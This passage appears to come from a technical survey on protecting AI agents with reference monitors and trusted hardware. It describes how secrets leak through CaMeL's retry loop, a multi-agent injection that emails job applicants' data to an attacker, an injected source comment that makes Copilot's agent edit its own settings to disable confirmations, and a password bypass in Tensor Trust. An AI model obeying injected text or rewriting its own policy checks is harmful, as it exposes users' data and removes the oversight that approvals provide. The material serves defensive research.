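Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if the program changes it in a branch that depends on an account balance, but not if the program skips the branch, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the balance. Secrets can also leak because CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether the policy blocks an attempt, and repeat this to recover the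 whole secret.

These subtle mistakes in a fairly small component show why a monitor's code needs verification as well as protected memory. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. An agent built on this interpreter completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

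CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A hostile entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the entry as data, so their programs didn't change. But the coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as trusted and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

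Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Policies that the agent can rewrite

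A monitor is no use if the agent can change the monitor's rules. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses such a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Copilot's agent mode asked the user before running terminal commands but could write files in the project folder without asking. That folder contained a settings file, so the agent could turn off all confirmations by changing one setting.

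An attacker could exploit this by adding a comment to a source file that tells the agent to change the setting and then run a command. The monitor followed its rules when it allowed the permitted write and then applied the new settings. Moving the monitor into a TEE would not have helped as long as the agent could edit its policy file. Microsoft later changed its editor to ask the user before the agent edits these settings files.

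Dongol's defence theorem describes how to rule out this kind of attack. It compares the real agent with an ideal one that has the same plan and monitor and reads untrusted text but never obeys instructions in it. The theorem requires the monitor to meet three conditions:

- By the time the agent has read its first untrusted text, the monitor refuses every action that an injected instruction could request.
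- A refused request leaves the monitor's own state unchanged.
- The refusals continue until the model starts a fresh session without the untrusted text.

If the agent otherwise follows its plan, an attacker can make it do or reveal only what suitable text could make the ideal agent do or reveal. Copilot didn't meet the conditions because a permitted write could end the refusals.

In the invoice example, the theorem rules out an additional payment that the plan never included. It doesn't rule out paying Mallory if the invoice names her as the payee, because the ideal agent would make that payment too. A monitor that refuses all payments once the agent has read an email would block it, but would also stop the agent from paying legitimate invoices.

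Dongol considers a list of approved payees as an alternative. This lets the agent pay its usual bills and stops payments to strangers, but an injected instruction could still make it pay someone on the list twice. User approval has a similar weakness if it covers a tool instead of an exact call. If a user approves "one email", an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send the attacker's email instead.

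A computer checked the proof of the theorem, but the proof concerns simplified models of agents. It assumes that the plan, the monitor and the user's own input are trustworthy, and it doesn't cover side channels.

### Checkers that trust what they receive

Dongol also examines programs that run partly inside a TEE and partly outside it. In one example, the protected part has a table that assigns the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the keys 11, 22, 33 and 44. To save time, it uses an outside program to find a key's position in the table. For key 33, a hostile host can supply position 0, which holds key 11. The protected part then returns 1 instead of 3, even though nobody has altered its memory. The protected part can prevent this by checking that the entry at that position has key 33.

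The same mistake could make a reference monitor apply the wrong permission. Storing the permissions outside the TEE is also risky, even if they're encrypted. Dongol shows how a host could restore an old copy of an encrypted counter and make a device issue the same one-time password twice. A host could restore an old permission table just as easily, so the monitor needs to keep a version number where the host can't roll it back.

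Using a language model as the checker lets the attacker's text influence the decision. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protected accounts by telling a model to grant access only to people who typed a secret code. Dongol identified 43 accounts that accepted the literal text "[correct password]" instead. An ordinary program that compared the typed text with the secret code would have refused access in all 43 cases. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often such attacks work.

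### Where to put the checker

The table compares four places for a component that authorises tool calls. It assumes that the agent has no other route to the tools.

| Place | Who could still alter the checker | Delay for each check |
|---|---|---|
| Same process as the agent | Anyone who runs code in that process | A function call |
| Separate process | Anyone who controls the operating system | Microseconds |
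| Separate virtual machine | Anyone who controls the hypervisor, unless the machine is confidential | Longer, especially if the call passes through the hypervisor |
| Separate device | Anyone who breaks into that device | A trip over a network or other connection |

A checker that runs in the agent's own process is the easiest kind to build but also the easiest to bypass. Protection keys can help, but only when combined with safeguards such as ERIM's. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined controlled access to files at the same privilege level as the code that processed untrusted input. One of the four was NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a separate security program. Such a wrapper therefore protects only the checks it moves out of the agent's reach.

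If the checker is a separate process, a bug in the agent can't overwrite it. The operator should also run the checker under a different user account and store its policy where the agent's account can't write. Otherwise, the agent could change the policy file, as Copilot did.

GIFT runs the checker in a separate virtual machine with its own operating system, so taking over the agent's kernel isn't enough to change the checker. This protection is lost if the checker and the agent share a confidential virtual machine. Forough and colleagues sketch such a design, in which one TEE holds the agent, its credentials and the tool-policy checks, so a single attestation covers all of them. An operator could instead use Intel SGX to protect the checker alone.

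Running the checker on a separate device with its own processor and memory keeps it out of reach even if an attacker takes over the hypervisor on the agent's server. The device still has to read requests from that server, so the code that reads them should be simple. Some researchers have also proposed processors with physically separate cores and memory for supervision.

Communication delay is rarely a reason to keep the tool-call checker close to the agent. Planning even the simplest tasks in the KNOX tests took 4.6 seconds, so a one-millisecond trip to another device would add only about 0.02%. But a monitor like GIFT's should stay on the same server as the GPU because it checks every kernel launch.
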